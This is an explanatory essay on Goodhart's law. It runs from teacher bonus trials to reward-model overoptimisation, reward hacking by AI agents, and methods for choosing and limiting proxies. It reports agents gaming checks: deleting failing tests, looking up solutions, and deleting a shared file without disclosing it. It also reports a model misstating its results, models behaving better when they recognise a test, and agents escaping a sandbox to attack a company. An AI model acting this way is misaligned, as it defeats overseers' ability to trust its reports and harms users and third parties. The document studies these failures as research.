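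The effect of incentives also depends on what people would otherwise have done with their time. In the multitask model, incentives do harm when they draw effort away from valuable unmeasured work, but Safelite's installers had been idle for much of the day. In India, an earlier national study had found a quarter of teachers absent on any given day and less than half teaching. Muralidharan and Sundararaman argue that bonuses are safer in such conditions because there is less good work to displace. They add that in an exam-based system, the best ordinary teaching may not differ much from test preparation. However, slack alone is not enough for bonuses to succeed, because Kenyan teachers were absent almost as often.

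Results can change as people learn how a reward works. In India, individual and shared bonuses had almost the same effect in the first year, and their effects differed only later. In Kenya, the effect on P grew from 0.13 to 0.22 as teachers came to understand the formula. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, describe a longer cycle in the job-training programme, in which the federal agency set measures, local managers learned to game them, and the agency adjusted the measures in response. A one-year trial may therefore underestimate both the benefits and the gaming.

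The length of follow-up also complicates the comparison between Kenya and India. The Kenyan gains in P had disappeared a year after the prizes stopped, whereas the five-year Indian results come from schools that were still receiving bonuses. Muralidharan and Sundararaman note that the effects of almost all education programmes seem to fade once the programmes end.

### Which cases become known

Nobody can estimate how often proxies fail from the number of published examples, because a cheating scandal makes the news, while a bonus scheme that works as planned interests few people outside the organisation. Writers on Goodhart's law also look for failures, because the law is about them.

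Other kinds of selection also make incentive schemes look more successful than they are. Gaming that works well stays hidden, and Jacob and Levitt's method missed most moderate cheating. Companies with embarrassing pay schemes have little reason to share their data. More than a dozen case studies, from tree planting to shoemaking, associate piece rates with higher productivity, but many of them come from trades where output is easy to count.

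Randomised trials are a better guide because researchers commit to them before they know the result, although journals may still prefer striking findings. Besides the trials in Kenya and India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two in New York and Tennessee, where performance pay had no effect on pupils' learning. None of the four trials found that bonuses reduced learning, though the Kenyan estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small loss. Glewwe and colleagues cite a non-randomised study that found a much wider gap. A Kentucky programme raised scores by 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations on the test that determined teachers' rewards, but by far less on another test.

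## How large is the gap in trained AI systems?

Unlike an education ministry, AI researchers can choose V themselves, build a proxy from it, and record both as they raise the optimisation pressure step by step. These experiments measure how V changes as the pressure grows. Studies of AI agents mostly test finished systems instead, and count how often a high score comes from cheating.

### The 2022 experiment

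Researchers had often seen V fall when they optimised too hard against a reward model, but measuring the fall takes a great many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large reward model, which they called the gold model. Their experiment had four steps:

1. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts. The gold model, with 6 billion parameters, scored both, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the preferred one.
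2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. Each small model was a proxy, P.
3. They optimised the language model's answers against P, either by picking the highest-scoring of n answers (best-of-n) or by reinforcement learning.
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model, which gave V.

They measured the pressure by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the starting one. For best-of-n the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is 1.2 for ten answers and 3.2 for 60,000. Counting V from its starting level, two curves fitted the results:

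best-of-n: V = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: V = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. A higher α makes V rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it start falling sooner.

To find the peak of the first curve, write it as αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero at d = α/(2β), and V at that point is α²/(4β). V returns to its starting level at d = α/β, twice as far out. The table shows the curve for α = 1 and two values of β, all invented, with V in standard deviations of the gold score:

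| Answers to choose from | d | V if β = 0.2 | V if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0.00 | 2.50 |

With β = 0.2, V peaks when the principal chooses from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 is over-optimisation, but it loses less than a tenth of the gain at the peak. Choosing from 200 billion leaves the principal no better off than picking an answer at random. Halving β doubles the height of the peak and moves it to 200 billion answers.

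The same method puts the peak of the reinforcement learning curve at ln d = α/β − 1, and V returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that value of d. Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise V and to over-optimise, so KL divergence is not a reliable way to compare the pressure each applies. When Gao and colleagues plotted V against P instead, the two curves looked much more alike.

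The researchers chose the form of the best-of-n curve from results with up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

### What moved the curve

Both constants changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. Under reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on size, but β was smaller for larger proxies, so V rose further before it started to fall.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Proxies trained on fewer predicted the gold model's preferences little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons raised V substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not.

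The size of the language model mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. They optimised models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same proxy. The larger one started with better answers and gained less, but V peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. The gap between P and V was also almost the same, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. However, they tested only two sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

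Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain why V fell, because with such error V always rises with P. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike those the proxy had learned from. This is the extremal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's list. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy would keep rewarding length even after extra length had stopped helping.

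The main limitation is that V was a model. The experiment measured how far small reward models departed from a large one, not how far any of them were from what people want. If people tend to prefer answers that only look right, a gold model trained on their choices will score those answers highly too, and V will appear to rise as the answers get worse. Errors shared by the gold model and its proxies would also make the gap look smaller than it is.

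### Later measurements

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with another language model, GPT-4, judging the answers in place of V. Correcting for the length of answers did not eliminate the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

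Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of data affects the curve, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They used the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they recorded the highest V that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 answers.

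In their theory, V is normally distributed across possible answers with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. If training may move the model by a KL divergence of at most K, then V can rise above its starting average by at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. If p is 1% and M is 300,000, the second term is 8.7, so V can gain at most 4.2σ. Letting the model drift beyond K = 8.7 does not raise this maximum, and ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ.

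In all the experiments, the peak rises very slowly with more data, but the results don't firmly establish the formula. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, and one based on ln M explained 99.0%. When Aouad and colleagues added noise to the comparisons, the ln M curve fitted slightly better for that proxy. A straight line in M fitted far worse in every case.

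The theory also explains why V stops rising but not why it falls. The proof that the ceiling is nearly attainable uses a proxy equal to the expected value of V given the comparisons. With such a proxy, more pressure never lowers V on average. Real reward models are not that well calibrated, and how V behaves past its peak depends on how they are miscalibrated.

In this work, V was again a model. In Yano and colleagues' tests, V was whether an answer was correct, and stronger selection still helped on average.

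### Passing the test and solving the task

For many AI agents, P is now an automatic check, such as a set of software tests. These checks are narrow because they score only the final result, not how the agent reached it. An agent that can edit the tests may delete the failing ones instead of fixing the bug, an example from the coding benchmark *ImpossibleBench*. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), notes that people still often assume such checks are hard to exploit.

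One way to measure the gap is to count how many passes are genuine. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study for the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. More than a third of the passes came from cheating, such as looking up published solutions. Some models' pass rates were up to five times their honest rates, and only one model never cheated.

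The honest rate may understate what the models can do, because some of those that cheated might have solved the task without cheating. Each model tried each task once per prompt, so the result for each model under one prompt rests on 23 runs. The average over all 22 models is much more reliable.

Earlier audits had found far less cheating. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST, which found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The 0.3% is a share of all logs, not just of passes, and NIST was analysing historical data collected for other purposes. NIST warns that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

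Researchers disagree about how well cheating can be detected. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, and compared three detectors: extra tests that the agent never saw, a language model acting as judge, and a check for changes to the test files. They also reviewed runs by hand. The language model judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests added little. *EvilGenie* reports explicit reward hacking by the coding agents Codex (OpenAI) and Claude Code (Anthropic).

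Efroni (2026) argues in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and language models can be unreliable judges, and instead plants loopholes whose use a program can detect. This removes most of the doubt about whether an agent used a planted loophole, but it does not count the loopholes that nobody planted.

### Does cheating spread to other tasks?

If an agent cheats only where a test is weak, developers can repair the test, but cheating matters more if a system that learns it in one place also does it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude from recent studies that harmless-looking shortcuts can generalise into broader misbehaviour, including deception. They suggest that a model can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that this habit carries over to other settings.

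*Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* tested part of this claim directly. It used a model to generate artificial tasks, each with a description of how the reward was calculated, trained models to exploit some of them, and found that the behaviour carried over to others. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic published a stronger result in August 2026, finding that models that had learned to cheat in training later showed more serious forms of misalignment.

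Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When they knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

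Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection, since 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected a teammate's attempt. The effect also persisted on a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted earlier cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen no cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

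A model's cheating rate depends on its surroundings. Vaid held the models fixed while changing what the agents saw, and their cheating rates ranged from 2% to 94%.

### Cheating rates in December 2026

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. The tracker's reward-hacking benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It tests 20 models on 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

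As Faisal describes the criteria, an agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one run, an agent had to free space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The amount of space freed was P, and the other team's file was an unmeasured dimension, like the vase in the robot's path.

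These are some of the results:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

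Four models with downloadable weights had rates between 16.6% and 44.1%. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The differences between the top and the bottom of the table are far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%.

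An average over scenarios can also hide which scenarios a model cheats in, and this matters to users. A model that always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest scores 8%, as does a model that cheats at random in 8% of runs in every scenario. A company whose work resembles one of the two bad scenarios should avoid the first model, while a company with different work might prefer it.

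### Why a lower rate can mislead

The newer models in the table cheat much less than their predecessors. Claude Opus's rate fell from 14.1% in version 5 to 4.1% in version 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 models scored 8.0 to 19.5%, against 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Better training may account for much of this, but a more capable model also has less need to cheat because it can do more of the tasks honestly.

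*Principled interpretability of reward hacking* found this kind of trade-off in three older models (GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro) playing noughts and crosses and chess against a computer. The models cheated less when they had a workable honest option and more as that option got worse. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks that required tools. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. The paper suggests that current training suppresses cheating only while an honest solution is within reach.

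Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model can solve half of a set of tasks honestly and cheats on half of the rest, so it cheats on 25% of the whole set. A second model can solve 95% honestly and cheats on four fifths of the rest, so it cheats on 4% of the set. The second model is the better choice for these tasks, but it is more likely to cheat on a task it can't solve honestly. If its owner gives it harder tasks, of which it can solve only half honestly, its cheating rate rises to 40%, which is higher than the first model's rate on the original tasks.

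A model might also behave better because it recognises the test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt models into cheating and added one line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely changed the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one unusual environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, tests that a model can recognise will understate how often it cheats in real use. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't learn them in training, but a model can still notice that a situation looks artificial.

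The same post shows how much the measured rate of cheating depends on the choice of scenarios. On another benchmark, still in development, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30%, although both had a rate of 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. Cheating was also hard to judge. Some runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating looked at first like grading errors, but on closer reading, Fable 5.2 had described its solutions with numbers that differed materially from those in its code.

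A cheating rate is therefore a proxy too. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on tests that someone built. A developer that chooses among versions of a model by their scores on such tests is optimising for those scores, and should expect some of the measured improvement to be error.

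### From a cheating rate to a loss

The expected loss per task from cheating is the chance of cheating on the tasks people actually assign, multiplied by the average harm when it happens. Even a perfectly measured rate is therefore not enough to calculate the loss. Suppose one agent cheats in 10% of runs, but its cheats are crude and reviewers soon catch them, so each costs £5 on average. Another cheats in 1% of runs, but nobody notices until later, so each cheat costs £200 on average. The first agent's cheating costs its owner an average of £0.50 per run, and the second's costs £2.

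Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests in which it told models what was allowed and counted any breach as cheating. It used a language model to look for breaches and treats the results as lower bounds, since some will have escaped notice. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports the institute's warning that the harm could grow with capability even if the rate of cheating stays the same, because more capable models may find cheats that are harder to detect and do more damage.

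Cheating by AI agents on a test has already caused harm outside the test. Faisal writes that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. An average over benchmark runs gives almost no weight to such an event, though it may do more harm than thousands of ordinary cheats.

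Evidence from everyday use is broader but much weaker. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents, which a language model sorted by type and severity. About 41% describe no real damage, 38% a loss that the user could recover, 17% a significant loss and 3% severe or irreversible harm. Only 217 are labeled as reward hacking, and most concern other faults, such as doing more than the user asked. Nobody has verified the reports or counted the tasks that went well, so we can't calculate a failure rate from them. People are also more likely to post about a deleted database than a small annoyance, and they cannot report cheating they never discovered.

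## How should a proxy be chosen, and how hard should it be optimised?

A principal who cannot observe V in time to act on it can often observe it later, or in a few cases, and use those observations to choose a better proxy. The principal can also limit how hard an agent optimises the proxy. Both approaches require some knowledge of V, but methods differ in how much they need, how much value they give up, and what happens when that knowledge is wrong.

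### Predicting the long-term effect

Websites and apps try out changes with A/B tests, randomised experiments that give a change to only some users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. These platforms typically run a test for between three days and three months, but they care about results such as how many people will still be using the service in six months.

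Governments have the same problem. A ministry that tries smaller classes wants to know whether more pupils will eventually graduate, but at first it has only their test scores. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) solve this in *The Surrogate Index* by combining two datasets. The experiment provides pupils' class sizes and test scores. Older records provide other pupils' test scores and whether they graduated, but not their class sizes. The surrogate index is the value of V predicted from a person's short-term results and background, using the older records.

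In the simplest version, the weights come from a linear regression. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra point in maths goes with a 0.5 percentage point higher chance of graduating in the older records, and each extra point in reading with 0.3. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, then

predicted effect on V = 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6 percentage points

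The prediction is right on average under three assumptions:

1. **Unconfoundedness:** the experiment compares like with like, as it does when chance decides who gets smaller classes.
2. **Surrogacy:** once we know a pupil's short-term results and background, knowing the class size would not improve the prediction of V.
3. **Comparability:** the short-term results predict V in the same way in both sets of data.

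Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from randomised trials in four places. They hid the long-term results for one place, Riverside, and used the other three as the older records. An index built from the first six quarters gave estimates close to the programme's actual long-term effect on employment, with standard errors 35% smaller than those obtained using V itself. An index can be more precise than V because it leaves out later fluctuations unrelated to the programme.

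Surrogacy is the assumption most likely to fail. Smaller classes might make pupils more persistent, which would help them later without raising their scores, and the index would miss that benefit. Drilling would make the index overstate the benefit. If teachers raised scores by the same 4 and 2 points through exam technique alone, the index would still predict 2.6 more graduates per hundred pupils. Lucas's objection applies here too, because the older records describe pupils whose teachers had less reason to drill them.

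Hidden causes can also bias an index. People with plenty of free time use an app more this week and are more likely to be using it next year. In an index fitted to their records, part of the effect of free time is counted as an effect of weekly use. As *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains, the index then overestimates long-term effects, and a change that raises short-term engagement may drive users away. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) proposes a correction for hidden causes of this kind. Sigerson and colleagues cite a practical example, a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

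Researchers cannot detect a failure of surrogacy from the two datasets, because neither records both the treatment and V. Athey and colleagues therefore suggest building a library of indices that have matched long-term results in several completed experiments. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports an encouraging case in which a rule for targeting customers based on an index of 18-month revenue improved on existing practice, while a rule based directly on the first six months' revenue made no detectable difference.

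### Learning from past experiments

A company that has measured both P and V in hundreds of past tests does not need to assume surrogacy. It can look at how the effects on P and V have varied together. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, treat each test's true effects on V and on several short-term measures as a random draw from one joint distribution. They judge a measure by how well its estimated effect in a new test would track the true effect on V:

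proxy quality = correlation of true effects / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true effects on P)

The numerator rewards a measure for moving with V. The denominator penalises it for being noisy, and the noise shrinks as the number of users in the test grows. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. Suppose measure A has a true correlation of 0.8 with V but is very noisy, while measure B has a correlation of 0.5 and much less noise. Let their true effects be unrelated to each other and have a variance of 1, and let the noise variances in a small test be 10 for A and 1 for B. A second test has a hundred times as many users:

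| Test | Quality of A | Quality of B | Best weights (A, B) | Quality of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.24 | 0.35 | 23%, 77% | 0.43 |
| Large | 0.76 | 0.50 | 60%, 40% | 0.91 |

Choosing how much weight to give each measure is mathematically the same problem as choosing shares to get the highest return for a given risk. A company should not give large weights to two measures that capture the same thing, just as an investor should not put a lot of money into two shares that always move together.

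The difficult step is estimating the correlation of the true effects, because the company sees only estimates. Errors in the estimates for P and V are often related, since both come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiastic users in the group that gets the change, both P and V will look better there. Tripuraneni and colleagues illustrate this with artificial data. The true effects have a variance of 0.01 and a correlation of 0.2, and the errors have a variance of 0.02 and a correlation of 0.7. The correlation of the estimates is then

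(0.2 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.02) / (0.01 + 0.02) = 0.53

A company that relied on this figure would think the proxy far better than it is. If the true correlation were −0.2, so that changes which raised P tended to lower V, the estimates would still have a correlation of 0.4. Running more tests of the same size would make the estimate more precise but no less wrong. The company can correct this by estimating the covariance of the errors from the variation between users within each test, and subtracting it. Here that leaves a covariance of 0.002 and a variance of 0.01, which gives the correct correlation of 0.2. The problem arises in practice, since many of the measures the researchers worked with had errors whose correlation with the errors in V was about 0.6.

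They tried the method on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, using three short-term measures chosen by experts. In tests not used to set the weights, the combination had a proxy quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier weighting method and 0.26 for the best single measure. If effects are normally distributed around zero, as was roughly true here, a quality of 0.30 means that the effect on the proxy has the same sign as the effect on V about 60% of the time. That is a modest success rate for a carefully chosen proxy, although many of the errors will involve effects too small to matter.

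A proxy can still be useful when a test is large enough to measure V directly. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) derives a weighted combination of the proxy and the direct measurement, with the proxy's weight depending on its past record and the size of the test.

### How often short-term measures mislead

Elaborate indices may not be worth the trouble. Most experts at the workshop found it hard to beat the short-term version of V, such as this week's daily users as a proxy for daily users in six months. They also distrusted indices that nobody could explain. Sigerson and colleagues report that in 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) argues that running more short tests is worth more than the extra reliability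 of long ones.

The experts agreed that effects rarely change sign over time, and suspected that published work exaggerates the danger because reversals make better stories. But the known reversals come from the changes where P and V are most likely to conflict. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but later rose above that of a comparison group. Facebook removed some quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month, but less active after two years. Comparing effects at two weeks with effects at two months could easily miss such a slow reversal.

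The experts preferred proxies learned from experiments to those learned from other records, but few platforms have run enough long experiments for this. Both approaches also rely on the next change resembling past ones, which becomes less likely once a company rewards its teams for raising the proxy. Weights that predict V well may therefore not be the right weights for a bonus.

### Penalties and early stopping

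Even a well-chosen proxy can fail under enough pressure. The KL penalty is the usual limit in training language models. Developers maximise

average P − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best by this standard multiplies the starting probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(P/β). If β is 1 and one answer scores 2 points more than another, the ratio of their probabilities rises about 7 times. If β is 0.5, it rises about 55 times. The penalty itself uses no information about V, but developers need some to choose β. It also gives up good answers that the starting model would rarely write, and heavy-tailed scores can defeat it.

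Developers can also stop training when V starts to fall. Too much training can make a model wordy, flattering or rigid even without a measurable fall, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The same idea applies to picking the best of n answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, which searches for the best setting of the selection method rather than just increasing n, and finds that it significantly outperforms standard best-of-n.

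This kind of stopping needs repeated measurements of V. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives a stopping rule that needs only a limit on how wrong the proxy is. The paper describes an agent's behaviour by how often it takes each action in each of a finite number of states, with later steps counting for less. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and all the points the agent can reach form a solid with flat faces, usually in many more than three dimensions. V and P are both sums of rewards weighted by these frequencies, so each rises fastest in a single fixed direction. The angle between the two directions, θ, measures how far P is from V.

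Training on P moves the point in P's direction until it reaches a face of the solid, then along the face in the direction that raises P fastest. V rises on the first stretch if θ is less than 90 degrees. At each new face the path turns further away from P's direction, and V may start to fall after one of these turns.

If the path is at an angle a to P's direction, P rises in proportion to cos a. V's direction could be another θ further away, so V is certain to rise only if a + θ is less than 90 degrees, which is the same as cos a being greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop when the gain in P per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its rate on the first stretch. For θ = 30 degrees, that is half the initial rate:

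| Angle of the path to P | Gain in P | Gain in V, worst case | Gain in V, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| 70° | 0.34 | −0.17 | 0.77 |

The agent stops before the last stretch because V might fall there, but it gives up any gain it would have made if V had risen quickly instead.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the stopping rule in small artificial worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. V fell from its peak in 19.3% of experiments without the rule. The rule prevented every fall, but stopping early gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the world. A principal who can tolerate an occasional fall may therefore do better without the rule. The 19.3% depends on how the researchers generated the worlds and rewards, and is not an estimate for real systems.

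A principal who can measure V in some cases, even at great expense, can estimate θ. If the estimate is too high, the agent stops too soon, and if it is too low, the result can be as bad as with no rule. The rule also requires the frequencies of all states and actions, which are hard to estimate in a large environment.

### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Another way to limit optimisation pressure is to avoid always choosing the action with the highest score. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks the actions by P, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of those at random.

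No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. So if harm is never negative, expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the agent copied that distribution. If q is 1% and the trusted distribution has an expected harm of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01. The bound holds however P is related to harm, so the principal does not need to know where the proxy goes wrong.

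In the earlier example with a million outcomes, P was accurate for all but one, and an agent that searched them all always chose the bad one. A quantilizer that gives every outcome the same base probability and uses q = 1% would choose at random among the 10,000 with the highest scores. It would pick the bad outcome one time in 10,000, and V would average 0.90.

Picking the best of n random actions has a similar guarantee, because it makes no action more than n times as likely. Best-of-100 and a quantilizer with q = 1% therefore have the same bound, but the quantilizer does better. If V and the error are both standard normal, its choice has an average V of 1.88, compared with 1.77 for best-of-100. Taylor proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit harm in this way. However, they don't favour the very best actions over the rest of the top fraction q. Errors are harmless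 in this example, so harder optimisation does better, with an average V of 2.72 for the best of 10,000.

The principal needs to know that the trusted distribution is safe, which can be hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it leads to disaster in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases, the principal would need to observe about 30,000 cases without a disaster. If the expected harm were 0.01 instead of 0.0001, the bound for q = 1% would be 1, which may offer no protection.

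Quantilizers also limit harm less effectively when decisions are repeated. Suppose a disaster requires two particular actions in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time. If people choose them independently, they cause the disaster once in 10,000 attempts. If the proxy ranks these actions highest, a quantilizer with q = 1% that makes each decision separately will take both every time. This multiplies the expected harm by 10,000, whereas a single decision could multiply it by at most 100. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to choosing a whole policy in a world with finitely many states, and shows that finding a suitable policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

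### Staying where the proxy is accurate

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, begin with how people choose a proxy. A designer of self-driving cars who wants to reduce everyone's travel time might choose average speed as a proxy, because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter travel times. But when the researchers trained simulated cars to raise average speed, the cars learned to block the motorway's entrance ramps. Traffic on the motorway flowed freely while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

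Their definition therefore compares P and V under a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving. P is a correlated proxy if its correlation r with V is positive across the situations and actions that occur under that policy. In their narrower sense, reward hacking occurs when optimising P makes V lower than it was under the reference policy.

They prove a lower bound on the change in V. Measure the gains in P and V in standard deviations under the reference policy. Then

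gain in V ≥ (1/r) × (gain in P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of (new probability / old probability) − 1 under the new policy. The proof splits P into a part that moves with V and a remainder that is uncorrelated with V under the reference policy. The new policy can raise the remainder by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²), so any gain in P beyond that must come from V.

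Suppose r is 0.8 and P is normally distributed, and the new policy picks at random from the top part of the old one's choices, as a quantilizer would:

| Part kept | Gain in P | √χ² | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if P and V are jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Top 25% | 1.27 | 1.73 | 0.29 | 1.02 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | −0.06 | 1.40 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | −4.13 | 2.13 |

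Even with a correlation of 0.8, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement from selecting the top 10%. A principal who insisted on guaranteed improvement would stop near the top 25%. In the jointly normal case, this would mean giving up more than half of the gain available from selecting the top 1%.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend two changes to the usual KL penalty. The first is to replace KL divergence with χ², which grows much faster when a policy favours outputs that used to be very rare. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, a model raised the frequency of some outputs from one in a billion to 1%. The KL divergence was only 0.15, but χ² was about 100,000.

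The penalty for departing from a reference policy can apply to the situations the agent reaches as well as to its actions. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions, but the patients' blood sugar drifted far outside the healthy range. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

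The researchers compared the penalties in five environments. The table gives V, where higher is better, at the best strength found for each penalty:

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions | Trained on V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
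| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, V fell below its value under the reference policy every time. Penalising situations as well as actions made a large difference in the diabetes and tomato-watering robot simulations. In the pandemic simulation, the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on situations, but this recovered only a small part of what training on V achieved. The chatbot's advantage from χ² was small, and V in that experiment was a larger reward model.

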